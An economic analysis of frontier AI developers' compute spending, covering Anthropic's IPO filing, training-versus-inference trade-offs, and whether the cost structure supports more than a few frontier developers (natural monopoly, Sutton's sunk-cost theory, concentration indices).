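Anthropic's total compute spending also fell relative to revenue until the middle of 2026. It dropped from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to *AI*, a newsletter article about the filing (Parekh, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it rose to 58 cents, as compute spending grew by $4.3 billion to $9.9 billion and revenue grew by $5.4 billion to $17.0 billion. Anthropic therefore spent an additional 80 cents on compute for each additional dollar of revenue that quarter.

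Some of the extra compute went to research, but the shortage also raised the price. According to Anthropic, its $5 billion of short-term capacity cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year deals. When demand exceeds the capacity a developer has booked, additional users can therefore be the most expensive to serve, although in the textbook cost structure each additional user costs less than the average one.

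### Paying for the busiest hour

People use AI models more at some times of day than at others, and a provider that wants to serve everyone needs enough chips for the busiest hour. If demand in that hour is twice the average, half of the capacity is idle on average, and the full cost of each token is twice what it would be with steady use. Adding a user who is active only at peak times therefore costs far more than adding one who is active off-peak.

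At quiet times, the only extra cost is electricity, which is a small part of the total. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour it uses 80 cents' worth of power an hour, a twentieth of the $16 hourly rent. In Epoch AI's estimate for a one-gigawatt data centre, operation is likewise a small share, about a tenth of the annual cost if the owner spreads the purchase over five years.

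Providers can use some of the capacity that would otherwise sit idle when demand is low. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered half-price processing to customers willing to wait up to a day for results, and a developer can also use idle chips for research. Neither option helps a provider that has booked far more capacity than it can use at any time of day.

### Contracts for capacity that doesn't exist yet

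Data centres take years to build, so developers reserve capacity long before they need it. Many of their contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the developer must pay for the capacity even if it goes unused. Anthropic's contracts last from one to 20 years, and some don't begin until 2031 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

The first version of Anthropic's prospectus left the total blank (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*), so reporters added up the individual contracts and got different answers. Forlini's total was between $542 billion and $567 billion, Kahn's as much as $750 billion, and Parekh's about $800 billion. Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion in an amendment on 2 November. Rijo reported that this covers purchase commitments and leases signed by 30 September, as well as those signed later, nearly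 all of them for compute and infrastructure.

At its third-quarter rate of spending, Anthropic would need more than 22 years to spend that much. Even if it could spread the payments evenly over 20 years, it would owe about $45 billion a year, more than it now spends on compute. The payments will probably come sooner. Anthropic has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX by the end of 2029, which would mean paying that supplier alone an average of more than $30 billion a year. Its chip leases typically run for about five years, a quarter as long as some of its power agreements, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

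Anthropic may not have to pay all of the $895.4 billion. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) found that the company could not cancel about $441 billion, or 70%, of seven contracts worth $630 billion. That $441 billion includes $276.2 billion for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Sean (2026) explained in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. If a data centre opens late, the payments start late.

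Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Kahn reported that about 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It has been offering cheaper tokens to customers who share the risk by signing multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

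### How much of the bill could Anthropic stop paying?

The parts of the serving cost adjust at very different speeds.

| Part of the cost | How soon the developer can reduce it |
|---|---|
| Electricity in a data centre that the developer owns | Within the hour, as use falls |
| Chips under short-term contracts | When the contract ends |
| Chips under multi-year leases | After about five years |
| Long-term agreements for power | After as long as 20 years |

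Over an hour, the cost of serving users is almost fixed for a company like Anthropic. It rents most of its computing capacity, and under a take-or-pay contract it owes the same amount whether the chips are busy or idle. Over a year, it can let short-term contracts lapse, decline to sign new ones, or use its chips for something else. It needs five years or more to match most of its capacity to its actual number of users.

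In the third quarter of 2026, short-term contracts made up about half of Anthropic's compute spending, so the company had more room to cut that spending than its long-term commitments suggest. At that quarter's rate, it had revenue of $68 billion a year and spent $40 billion on compute. If customers halved their use, revenue would fall to $34 billion. Anthropic could then cut its compute spending to about $20 billion by dropping all its short-term capacity, if what remained was enough for its research as well as its customers.

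Anthropic intends to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open, according to Nolan. That will lower the cost of each token while the chips are busy, but the company won't be able to shed the cost if use falls. If short-term contracts made up only a tenth of the same $40 billion bill and customers halved their use, Anthropic would have $36 billion of compute costs and $34 billion of revenue.

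## How do developers divide compute between building models and serving them?

A developer can use the same chips to train its next model or to serve its customers, so it has to decide how much capacity to give each. It can also trade training costs against serving costs, so a developer that expects a billion users should build its model differently from one that expects a million.

### Two routes to the same quality

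Developers can shift compute from inference to training by training a smaller model on more data. According to Epoch AI, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, three times as many as inference, because the chips also have to work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each weight. If a model with half as many weights performs as well as a larger one after training on four times as much data, it takes about twice as much compute to train and half as much per token to run.

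| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 100 billion | 50 billion |
| Training data | 2 trillion tokens | 8 trillion tokens |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Inference compute per token | 2 × 10^11 FLOP | 1 × 10^11 FLOP |

The smaller model takes an extra 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and saves 10^11 FLOP on every token it later processes, so the savings match the extra training compute after 12 trillion tokens. A service that handles 100 billion tokens a day would process that many in four months. A service with a hundredth of that traffic would need 33 years, so it would do better to train the larger model, even though each answer would take more compute.

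A developer can also do the opposite and have a cheaper model use more compute for each answer. The model can write out its intermediate steps, search the web, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Repeated attempts work best when answers are easy to check, as with a computer program that either passes its tests or fails.

Epoch AI's estimates of each method's range come from a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson. When answers are easy to check, repeated attempts can replace up to 1,000 times as much training compute, but they require up to a million times as much inference compute. When answers are hard to check, repeated attempts can replace only ten times as much training compute and require about 28 times as much inference compute. Training a smaller model for longer has a narrower range, with up to about 16 times as much training compute reducing inference compute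 by a factor of five. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expect each method to cut either training or inference compute by a factor of ten while raising the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Developers can combine methods to make larger trade-offs.

### The cheapest split

Epoch AI approximates the tradeoff between training and inference compute as an even exchange, in which ten times more of one allows ten times less of the other. In its example, a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If the lab increases its training compute tenfold, it can cut its inference compute to a tenth and still give users answers of the same quality. It then uses 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101.

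The same reasoning gives the cheapest split for any number of users. Let T be the cost of training a model, N the number of users, and i the cost of inference for each user over the model's life. With an even exchange, doubling T halves i, so T × i stays the same for a given quality. Call that constant K. A better model needs a larger K. The developer wants the lowest possible value of

T + N × i, given that T × i = K

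Replacing i with K/T gives

total cost = T + KN/T

One more dollar of training adds a dollar to the first term and takes KN/T² dollars off the second. More training is worth buying until that saving has shrunk to exactly one dollar, which happens when T² = KN. At that point

T = N × i = √(KN)

total cost = 2√(KN)

The developer spends equal amounts on training and inference, and its total cost grows with the square root of the number of users. A developer with a tenth of the users should spend about 32% as much on training, and its total cost is also about 32% as high. Because that cost is divided among a tenth as many users, each one costs about 3.2 times as much for the same quality.

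The first section's hypothetical developer spent $1 billion on training and $50 a year on each user, so its K is $1 billion × $50. For each number of users, the table compares the developer's cost if it kept that design with its cost if it chose the cheapest split.

| Users | Average cost, original design | Cheapest training cost | Inference per user | Average cost, cheapest split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
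| 1 million | $1,050 | $224 million | $224 | $447 |
| 10 million | $150 | $707 million | $71 | $141 |
| 100 million | $60 | $2.2 billion | $22 | $45 |
| 1 billion | $51 | $7.1 billion | $7 | $14 |

With the original design, the average cost per user cannot fall below the $50 it takes to serve each one. A developer that can choose its split has no such minimum, because with more users it is worth spending more on training, which lowers the cost of serving each user. A developer with 1 million users then pays 10 times as much per user as one with 100 million, instead of 17.5 times. But a developer with 100 million users pays 3.2 times as much per user as one with a billion, whereas under the original design their costs per user were almost equal.

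A small departure from the best split adds little to a developer's total cost. If a developer spends r dollars on either training or inference for every dollar on the other, its total is (1 + r)/(2√r) times the minimum. That is 6% above the minimum at two to one, 25% above it at four to one, and about five times the minimum at Epoch AI's hundred to one. By the same formula, a developer that attracts four times as many users as it planned for when training its model spends 25% more than it would have with an accurate forecast.

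The exchange between training and inference may also be uneven. If ten times the training compute allowed a hundredfold cut in inference, a developer that split 300 units equally could reduce the total to 283 by using 26% more for training and 37% less for inference. The best split of 300 units would be 200 for training and 100 for inference. When β factors of ten in training replace α factors of ten in inference, the developer should devote a share α/(α + β) of its compute to training. That share is 37% for longer training of a smaller model, which takes 16 times the training compute to cut inference fivefold. Using ten times as much compute on one side as on the other would make sense only if one factor of ten on the larger side replaced about ten factors of ten on the smaller.

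### Where the exchange breaks down

Each method can reduce the cost of serving a user only so far. In the last row of the table, the developer cuts that cost from $50 to $7, a factor of seven. Training a smaller model for longer can cut it only by a factor of five, so the developer would need a second method for the rest. Once the developer has exhausted every method, the average cost can fall no further, and inference can grow to make up most of its spending. Epoch AI considers this the most likely way its conclusion could be wrong, although researchers may also find new methods that reduce the cost further.

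Extra inference compute cannot make up for every difference in quality between models. In board games, searching through more moves stops being a substitute for training as the model nears perfect play. Inference is also limited by how long customers will wait, since an answer that takes an hour is a different product from an equally good one that takes ten seconds.

A developer pays for training before it has customers and for inference later, when chips will probably do more work per dollar. This somewhat favours putting compute into inference. But chips are more likely to wait for data from memory during inference than during training, which makes each inference operation more expensive and favours training.

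The cost of experiments is a larger omission. T covers only the final run that produces the model, and final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Much of the rest goes on finding better methods, which can lower K and so make both training and inference cheaper in later models. If that research costs the same whatever the size of the final run, it adds to the total cost but doesn't change the best T.

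If experiments grow with the final run instead, the result changes. Suppose the developer pays m dollars for research in total for every dollar it spends on the final run. It should then minimise mT + N × i, and the answer is

mT = N × i = √(mKN)

In that case, total research compute should equal inference compute, and the final training run should be a small part of the research total. The truth is probably between these cases, because testing an idea at a larger scale takes more compute, while the number of ideas worth testing doesn't depend on how many people will use the model.

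### What the companies spend

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. About $5 billion of the 2024 total went to research, leaving a little under $2 billion for serving users.

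Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. It based the inference estimate on revenue of $4.5 billion and press reports of a 40% gross margin, which would leave 60% of revenue as the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's prospectus later gave a total of $7.33 billion for the year, compared with $6.8 billion for the two estimates combined, so at least one of them is probably too low. For the first half of 2026, the table counts everything except serving customers as research, so its $6.5 billion figure is an upper limit on research compute.

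| Developer | Period | Research compute | Serving customers | Research per $1 of serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.80 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | $1.00 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.50 |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | up to $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | up to $2.70 |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $3.70 |
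| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $20 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending fits the prediction that neither building models nor serving them should cost ten times as much as the other. A developer with a 2.7-to-1 split would pay only 13% more than the minimum, so it would have little reason to aim for an exact balance. But the fit is weak evidence for the theory, because the ratio depends on what counts as training. In 2024, OpenAI spent 2.8 times as much on research compute as on serving users, but its final training runs cost about $480 million, only about a quarter of what it spent on serving.

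The two smaller companies fit the theory less well. It implies that a developer with few users should spend little on training and compensate by using more inference per answer. Z.ai instead spent 20 times as much on research as on serving customers. It publishes the weights of many of its models, so other companies pay for much of the inference. It may also have been unable to attract customers with a cheaply trained model, no matter how much inference the model used per answer.

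Growth also raises research's share of spending in the accounts, because a developer trains models for next year's users while serving this year's. Anthropic's serving costs rose 135% in the year to the first half of 2026. If its customers use a model, on average, six months after the company pays to train it, serving costs will have grown by about half in between. Equal spending on research and serving over a model's life would then appear in the accounts as a ratio of 1.5 to 1, which is the ratio for 2025. Growth could explain the 2.7 to 1 ratio of early 2026 in the same way only if the gap were about 14 months, and Anthropic now replaces its models much faster than that.

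Sales through cloud companies make OpenAI and Anthropic harder to compare. When a customer uses an Anthropic model through Amazon or Google, Anthropic pays for the compute and books all of the revenue, according to Epoch AI. Until 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including the chips Microsoft used to serve those models would add around 25% to OpenAI's compute, and at most 50%. If those chips cost as much as OpenAI's own, adding 25% would have brought serving to about 60% of the total in 2025. Since a new agreement in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from Microsoft's cloud sales of its models.

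The figures for the rest of 2026 are mostly totals. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute this year, three times as much as last year. If it still divides its compute evenly, it will spend $25 billion on building models and $25 billion on serving them. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter. If it still spent 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue, serving cost about $2.5 billion, or a quarter of its spending. If it instead used all $5 billion of the short-term capacity it rented to serve customers, serving accounted for at least half.

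Anthropic measures efficiency as the ratio of revenue to compute spending, which doesn't show how it divides compute between building and serving models. The spending includes research, as Sacra notes, so the ratio worsens whether the company trains a larger model or pays more to serve each customer. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) criticize the prospectus for omitting the number of tokens the company processed and the cost of each.

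### One stock of chips

A developer can change how it divides its compute much faster than it can change the total. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, but it can move work between chips it already has. It has built software that assigns each job to one of several makes of chip at different cloud companies, and Forlini reports that this took years of investment. But a developer may not control the chips a cloud company uses to run its models, in which case it can't switch them to research.

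When a developer meets extra demand with chips it already has, it spends little more money but gets a slower start on its next model. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 for customers and 60,000 for research. If demand rises by a quarter, it can move 10,000 chips from research to customers. Its bill stays the same apart from a little electricity, but its researchers lose a sixth of their compute.

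A developer with a large research programme wastes less of the capacity it books for the busiest hour than a company that only runs other people's models, because its researchers can use the idle chips at night.

### Ord's argument about computation at the time of use

The square-root formula assumes that a developer first picks a level of quality and then finds the cheapest way to reach it. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) asked what would happen if most future gains in quality came from inference. At the time, press reports suggested that leading developers were getting only modest gains from more pre-training, while OpenAI's first reasoning models performed better the longer they worked on a problem.

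As a rough guide, Ord treats a tenfold increase in inference compute as equivalent to about a fivefold increase in pre-training compute (10 to the power of 0.7). A hundredfold increase in inference is then equivalent to about a 25-fold increase in pre-training (10 to the power of 1.4). This exchange is less even than Epoch AI's, but the most efficient split would still be nearly equal, with 59% of compute for training and 41% for inference.

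He also compared the compute used for pre-training and inference over a model's life. His typical model from the time of GPT-4 has a trillion weights, trains on 10 trillion tokens and writes 1,000 tokens per answer. On his simplified arithmetic, inference overtakes pre-training after 10 billion answers. He doesn't account for training using three times as much compute per token as inference, which would raise the number to 30 billion. A service with a billion users who each ask one question a day would produce that many answers in a month.

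How much a better model costs to run depends on how the developer improves it. Under the standard recipe for minimising training compute, a developer with ten times as much compute trains a model with about 3.2 times as many weights on about 3.2 times as much data. The larger model is better, but each token costs 3.2 times as much to produce. Training a smaller model for longer instead lowers the cost of inference.

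Ord's two extreme cases show who should prefer which kind of improvement.

| Change | Few users, so training dominates total cost | Many users, so inference dominates total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the pre-training | Total rises almost tenfold | Total rises about threefold |
| Ten times the inference per answer | Total barely changes | Total rises almost tenfold |

A developer with few users can therefore improve its model's answers cheaply by letting the model work longer, while one with a billion users would rather pay for training. Ord thinks a shift towards inference could leave more room for smaller companies, because the business would be less like software, which costs a lot to develop but little to copy.

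Developers can also vary the amount of inference compute from one request to the next. They might use 1,000 times the usual amount on a hard mathematical problem but not on a simple question, whereas a larger pre-training run raises the cost of every request. Customers who pay more can then get better answers from the same model, and OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most compute. A free copy of the weights also becomes less valuable, since whoever downloads them still has to pay for inference.

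The shift would also slow a new model's initial rollout, because a developer whose model needs 100 times as much inference per task can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips.

Developers now spend more on inference because the best models cost more to run and agents use far more tokens per task. But research budgets have been able to grow just as fast, so inference hasn't always taken a larger share of compute spending. At Anthropic, serving customers fell from about 40% of the compute bill in 2025 to 27% in the first half of 2026. At OpenAI, it rose from about a quarter in 2024 to a half in 2025.

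Extra inference compute also has limits. It helps most with long problems that need methodical work and with problems whose answers are easy to check. Many techniques stop improving the answer beyond a certain amount of compute, and raising that limit takes further research. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, but only because researchers had trained it to do so.

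### Inference that no customer asks for

Developers run their own models for research as well as for customers, and Ord argues that the consequences of more inference depend on which of these uses grows. Developers use inference for reinforcement learning, and they can also have a model write thousands of proofs or programs, discard those that fail and train the next model on the rest. For work without clear right answers, such as essays, the model can edit several drafts and keep the best, or filter out weaker documents from human writing.

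AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, was particularly successful at using inference to train its model. The program began with a model that suggested moves at random. For each move in a practice game, it called the model thousands of times to search through possible replies, which found better moves than the model could suggest on its own. After 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the model to predict the moves that the search would produce, then began another round with the improved model.

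After 40 days of training, DeepMind's program was far stronger than any human when it used search. Without search, the model had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. DeepMind ran an enormous amount of search during training, and could afterwards get professional-level moves from a single call to the model.

Ord suggests developers could do the same with language models by training each new model to answer directly what its predecessor could answer only after long reasoning. He warns that the process might stall early, need ever larger models, or work only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results.

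Researchers' coding agents and the long tests before each release also use inference. None of this inference grows when a customer signs up, so all of it is a fixed cost. The split between training and inference can therefore differ widely from the split between fixed costs and costs that grow with use. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on compute, with $3 billion for serving customers and $7 billion for research, and half of the research spending goes to running models. Inference then accounts for $6.5 billion, or 65% of the total, but only 30% of the total depends on how much customers use the model.

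A developer chooses its training costs according to how much use it expects, so they aren't a set amount it must pay to enter the business. They stop depending on use only once the run is over. Suppose the hypothetical developer wants better answers. It can let its current model work three times as long on each one, which raises the cost of serving a user from $50 to $150 a year. Or it can spend $4 billion on inference during training to get a model that gives equally good answers at the old cost. With 1 million users, longer answers cost an extra $100 million a year, a fortieth of the cost of the training. With 100 million users, they cost an extra $10 billion a year, so the training is cheaper if the model lasts a year. Over that year, the two options cost the same at 40 million users.

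## Does this cost structure leave room for more than a few frontier developers?

A developer with more customers can spread the cost of training over more use, so it can charge less than a smaller rival and still break even. If this advantage holds at every size, one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two could. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly.

### Why price competition may not pay for training

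The formal test compares the cost of producing a quantity Q in one firm with the cost of splitting it between two:

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q₁ + Q₂ = Q

A developer with a fixed training cost and a constant cost per user always passes this test, because a second firm would have to pay for training again. The hypothetical developer from the first section spent $1 billion on training and $50 a year on each user. One firm could serve 100 million users for $6 billion, while two would need $7 billion, or 17% more. With a billion users, one firm would need $51 billion and two would need $52 billion, only 2% more.

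Duplicated training is a modest waste in a large market, but price competition can still make it hard for two firms to survive. Suppose two developers have equally good models that each cost $1 billion to train and $50 per user per year to serve. If each charges $80 a year and has 50 million users, each earns $1.5 billion above its serving costs, or $500 million after training. If one cuts its price to $79 and wins all 100 million users, it earns $2.9 billion above its serving costs. The other has already spent its training money, so it would rather cut its own price than lose every customer. Both have reason to keep cutting until the price reaches $50, where they cover their serving costs but recover none of their training costs.

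Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, illustrate the same problem with a factory that could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would force both owners to sell at marginal cost. They add that if the first factory is full, a rival may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first firm could. This point holds for chips but not for training, because a developer can copy a model's weights onto as many new servers as it likes without training the model again.

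In late 2024, developers did seem to be in a price war over nearly identical products. Korinek and Vipra (2024) noted in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the leading developers' prices barely seemed to cover their variable costs. In blind comparisons, users preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only 58% of the time.

At least one leading developer has since charged well above marginal cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's prices averaged more than six times its serving costs. Customers' habits may help explain this. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied how businesses used models through Microsoft's cloud and through OpenRouter, a marketplace offering software developers hundreds of models. More than half of the firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others still gave one model over 90% of their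 use. When Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, it mostly replaced older versions of Sonnet and had little effect on the use of rival companies' models. Customers who see real differences between models don't all leave when a rival cuts its price, so several developers can charge more than marginal cost at the same time.

### How many developers the market can pay for

The break-even condition in *The Reverse Big Push* is for a single supplier. If several equal developers share the market, each gets only a fraction of the total use. The largest number that can break even is therefore

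number of developers = total gross profit ÷ fixed cost per developer

Suppose customers spend $150 billion a year on frontier models and serving those customers costs $30 billion, leaving $120 billion in gross profit. If each developer must spend $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier, about what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, the market can support six developers of equal size. If that fixed cost doubles to $40 billion, the market can support three.

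Developers are rarely equal, and an uneven split reduces the number further.

| Share of gross profit | Gross profit | Left after a fixed cost of $20 billion | Left after a fixed cost of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | $54 billion | $34 billion | $14 billion |
| 25% | $30 billion | $10 billion | –$10 billion |
| 15% | $18 billion | –$2 billion | –$22 billion |
| 10% | $12 billion | –$8 billion | –$28 billion |
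| 5% | $6 billion | –$14 billion | –$34 billion |

Only two of the five developers cover the lower fixed cost, and only one covers the higher. New entrants can also reduce total gross profit by pushing prices down. If prices fell by a fifth and use stayed the same, revenue would fall to $120 billion and gross profit to $90 billion, enough to cover the lower fixed cost for four equal developers instead of six.

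A developer can stay in the market without covering its costs if it has another source of money. Investors have funded years of losses at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google can use profits from its other businesses. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a company that owns a cloud platform can also spread its fixed costs across many services. A model that improves Google's search engine and office software doesn't have to earn back its whole cost from people who buy access to it.

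### Korinek and Vipra's changing assessment

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have analysed this market in two papers, and their view changed between the two. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) found a tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models and expected intense competition among less capable ones. They noted that having a single producer would be cheapest, because several companies would otherwise pay to train models for the same tasks, but that this producer would have substantial market power.

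Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that outranked the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter. They now described competition as fierce but doubted it would last. Digital platforms went through a similar phase in the early 2000s, when many companies lost money for years in the hope of dominating a market. Eventually the losses became unsustainable, and one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

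Only some of the forces that produced those monopolies apply to AI models. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, but one person's use of ChatGPT does little to make it more useful to others. Developers can learn from their users' conversations, though Korinek and Vipra didn't consider this the main source of better models. Goldstein and Salib go further, arguing that progress now depends mostly on the practice environments that engineers build for reinforcement learning. Economies of scale do apply, and so do economies of scope, since one model can plan a holiday, check software and edit a report. Korinek and Vipra also identified a newer advantage: a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster.

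They could not say whether fixed costs or the market would grow faster. Rising fixed costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, but better models also make the market larger. At Anthropic, revenue grew faster than compute spending until the middle of 2026. This is weak evidence about the market as a whole, because some of Anthropic's growth may have come from taking business from rivals.

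### Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs

Even if revenue keeps growing faster than today's fixed costs, the number of developers may not rise. The economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Technology determines some fixed costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient sugar refinery. As the market for sugar grows, it has room for more refineries, and concentration can fall towards zero. Other fixed costs are endogenous, meaning each firm chooses how much to spend on advertising or research to make its product more attractive. In a larger market, the same improvement brings in more revenue, so each firm spends more. The fixed cost then grows with the market, leaving no room for more firms.

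Sutton tested this on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, larger markets could be much less concentrated. In industries that advertised heavily, such as soft drinks and frozen food, concentration stayed above a minimum level no matter how large the market was. He later applied the theory to research spending.

The $120 billion example can show how this works, using a simpler model than Sutton's. Let G be the total gross profit and n the number of equal developers. Suppose that a developer that spends twice as much on research as a rival earns 2 to the power r times as much gross profit. If r is 1.25, it earns about 2.4 times as much. Starting from an equal split, a developer that raises its research spending by 1% increases its gross profit by r × (1 − 1/n) per cent. It stops when another dollar of research would bring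 in only a dollar, at which point

research spending per developer = r × (1 − 1/n) × G/n

Each developer's gross profit is G/n, so it can afford this spending only if r × (1 − 1/n) is no more than 1. When r is greater than 1, this means

n ≤ r/(r − 1)

The limit does not depend on the size of the market, G. With r at 1.25, the limit is five developers, each of which earns $24 billion and spends all of it on research. With six, each would want to spend $20.8 billion to earn $20 billion. If total gross profit quadrupled to $480 billion, the limit would still be five, and each would spend $96 billion.

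The result depends on how strongly buyers reward research spending. If r were 2, so that a developer with twice the research budget earned four times as much, only two developers could survive. If r were 1, each developer would have some profit left over, and if start-up costs stayed the same, a market four times as large could support twice as many developers. Sutton's limit applies only to the large firms that compete on quality, and any number of small firms can sell cheaper products beside them.

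### Does frontier AI fit the theory?

The number of leading developers has hardly changed as the market has grown. Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Korinek and Vipra's top four developers in November 2024 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Goldstein and Salib named the same four in early 2026, with some doubt about xAI.

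Spending has also risen with revenue, as the theory predicts. Anthropic made a small operating loss on that $17 billion in revenue. Companies can grow quickly and make losses for other reasons, but the figures look much like the example, in which competition uses up the whole gross profit.

Two years is a short test, and scarce chips could also explain why so few developers have reached the frontier. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) calls compute the most significant bottleneck. If chip supply limits the number of developers, more chip factories could let others in. Under Sutton's theory, however, the existing leaders would buy much of the new supply.

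It is less clear whether buyers reward quality strongly enough. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used models close to the frontier, while people using AI for translation or role-play mostly chose much less capable ones. When all the tokens in their data are ranked by the capability of the model that produced them, even the token at the 90th percentile came from a model well below the best available. But the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant while the price of any given level of capability fell sharply, which suggests that many customers kept moving to better models. Token counts also understate the frontier's importance, because the best models cost far more per token.

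Goldstein and Salib note that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more training compute, so getting ahead on quality is expensive, which lowers r. The value of r may be high for programming, where a slightly more reliable agent can save a customer hours of work, and low for translation.

In that case, only part of the market pays for frontier development. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* describes a hypothetical scenario in which leading developers recover their costs from a minority of customers who need the best models, while cheap open-weight models handle routine work. If half of the $120 billion came from routine work and went to other companies, the remaining $60 billion would support only three frontier developers at $20 billion each.

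Specialisation could leave room for a few more frontier developers. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model dominated every use, and that models of similar capability often led in different uses. If research that improves a model's programming does little to improve its marketing copy, a developer can't win every kind of customer by spending more on one general model. But economies of scope favour general developers, who can spread one training cost over all these uses.

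### What the market-share figures measure

Du reports that concentration in the market for running language models fell steeply, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500.

| | Early 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 4,558 | 2,086 |
| Number of equal companies that would give the same index | 2.2 | 4.8 |
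| OpenAI's share | 65% | 34% |
| Combined share of the four largest | about 95% | 81% |

The index fell by 54%, and Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and has gone from highly to moderately concentrated. Du uses a threshold of 2,500 for a highly concentrated market, but US competition authorities lowered theirs to 1,800 in 2023. The market is still highly concentrated by that standard.

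The larger problem is how Du measures the shares. The paper combines posted prices for 318 models, records of how developers trained their models, and 62 historical prices. None of this data includes sales volumes. Du acknowledges this and reports estimating the shares from a proxy, but doesn't say what the proxy is.

These shares probably measure use rather than revenue. OpenAI's revenue had passed an annual rate of $25 billion by early March 2026, according to a news report that Goldstein and Salib cite. If that was 34% of the market, the whole market would be worth about $74 billion a year. Du gives the Chinese developer DeepSeek a 13% share, which would be almost $10 billion a year. That seems high for a company that publishes its weights and charges some of the lowest prices. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's revenue includes chatbot subscriptions as well as sales to software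 developers.

Models' share of use can differ greatly from their share of revenue. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models consistently had less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter and cost about 90% less than closed models of similar capability. If they had 30% of the tokens and every token were sold at that discount, they would earn only about 4% of the revenue.

The result also depends on who counts as the seller. Korinek and Vipra reproduce an estimate that OpenAI had 39% of customer spending at the end of 2023, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Microsoft was mostly selling OpenAI's models. The index is at least 2,470 if the two are counted as separate companies and at least 4,810 if they are treated as one developer. That difference is about as large as the decline Du reports over three years.

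### New entrants and retreating developers

Other counts show many new companies, although most are not at the frontier. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of developers of language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over the past three years, the number with a model on the "economic frontier", the best performance available at a given price, rose from two to eight. A cheap model can be on this frontier without being among the most capable, so these eight developers are not necessarily all rivals at the top. The OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic. Demirer and colleagues likewise found that the number of developers on OpenRouter almost doubled in 2025, from 43 to 85, while the number with closed models stayed fairly stable.

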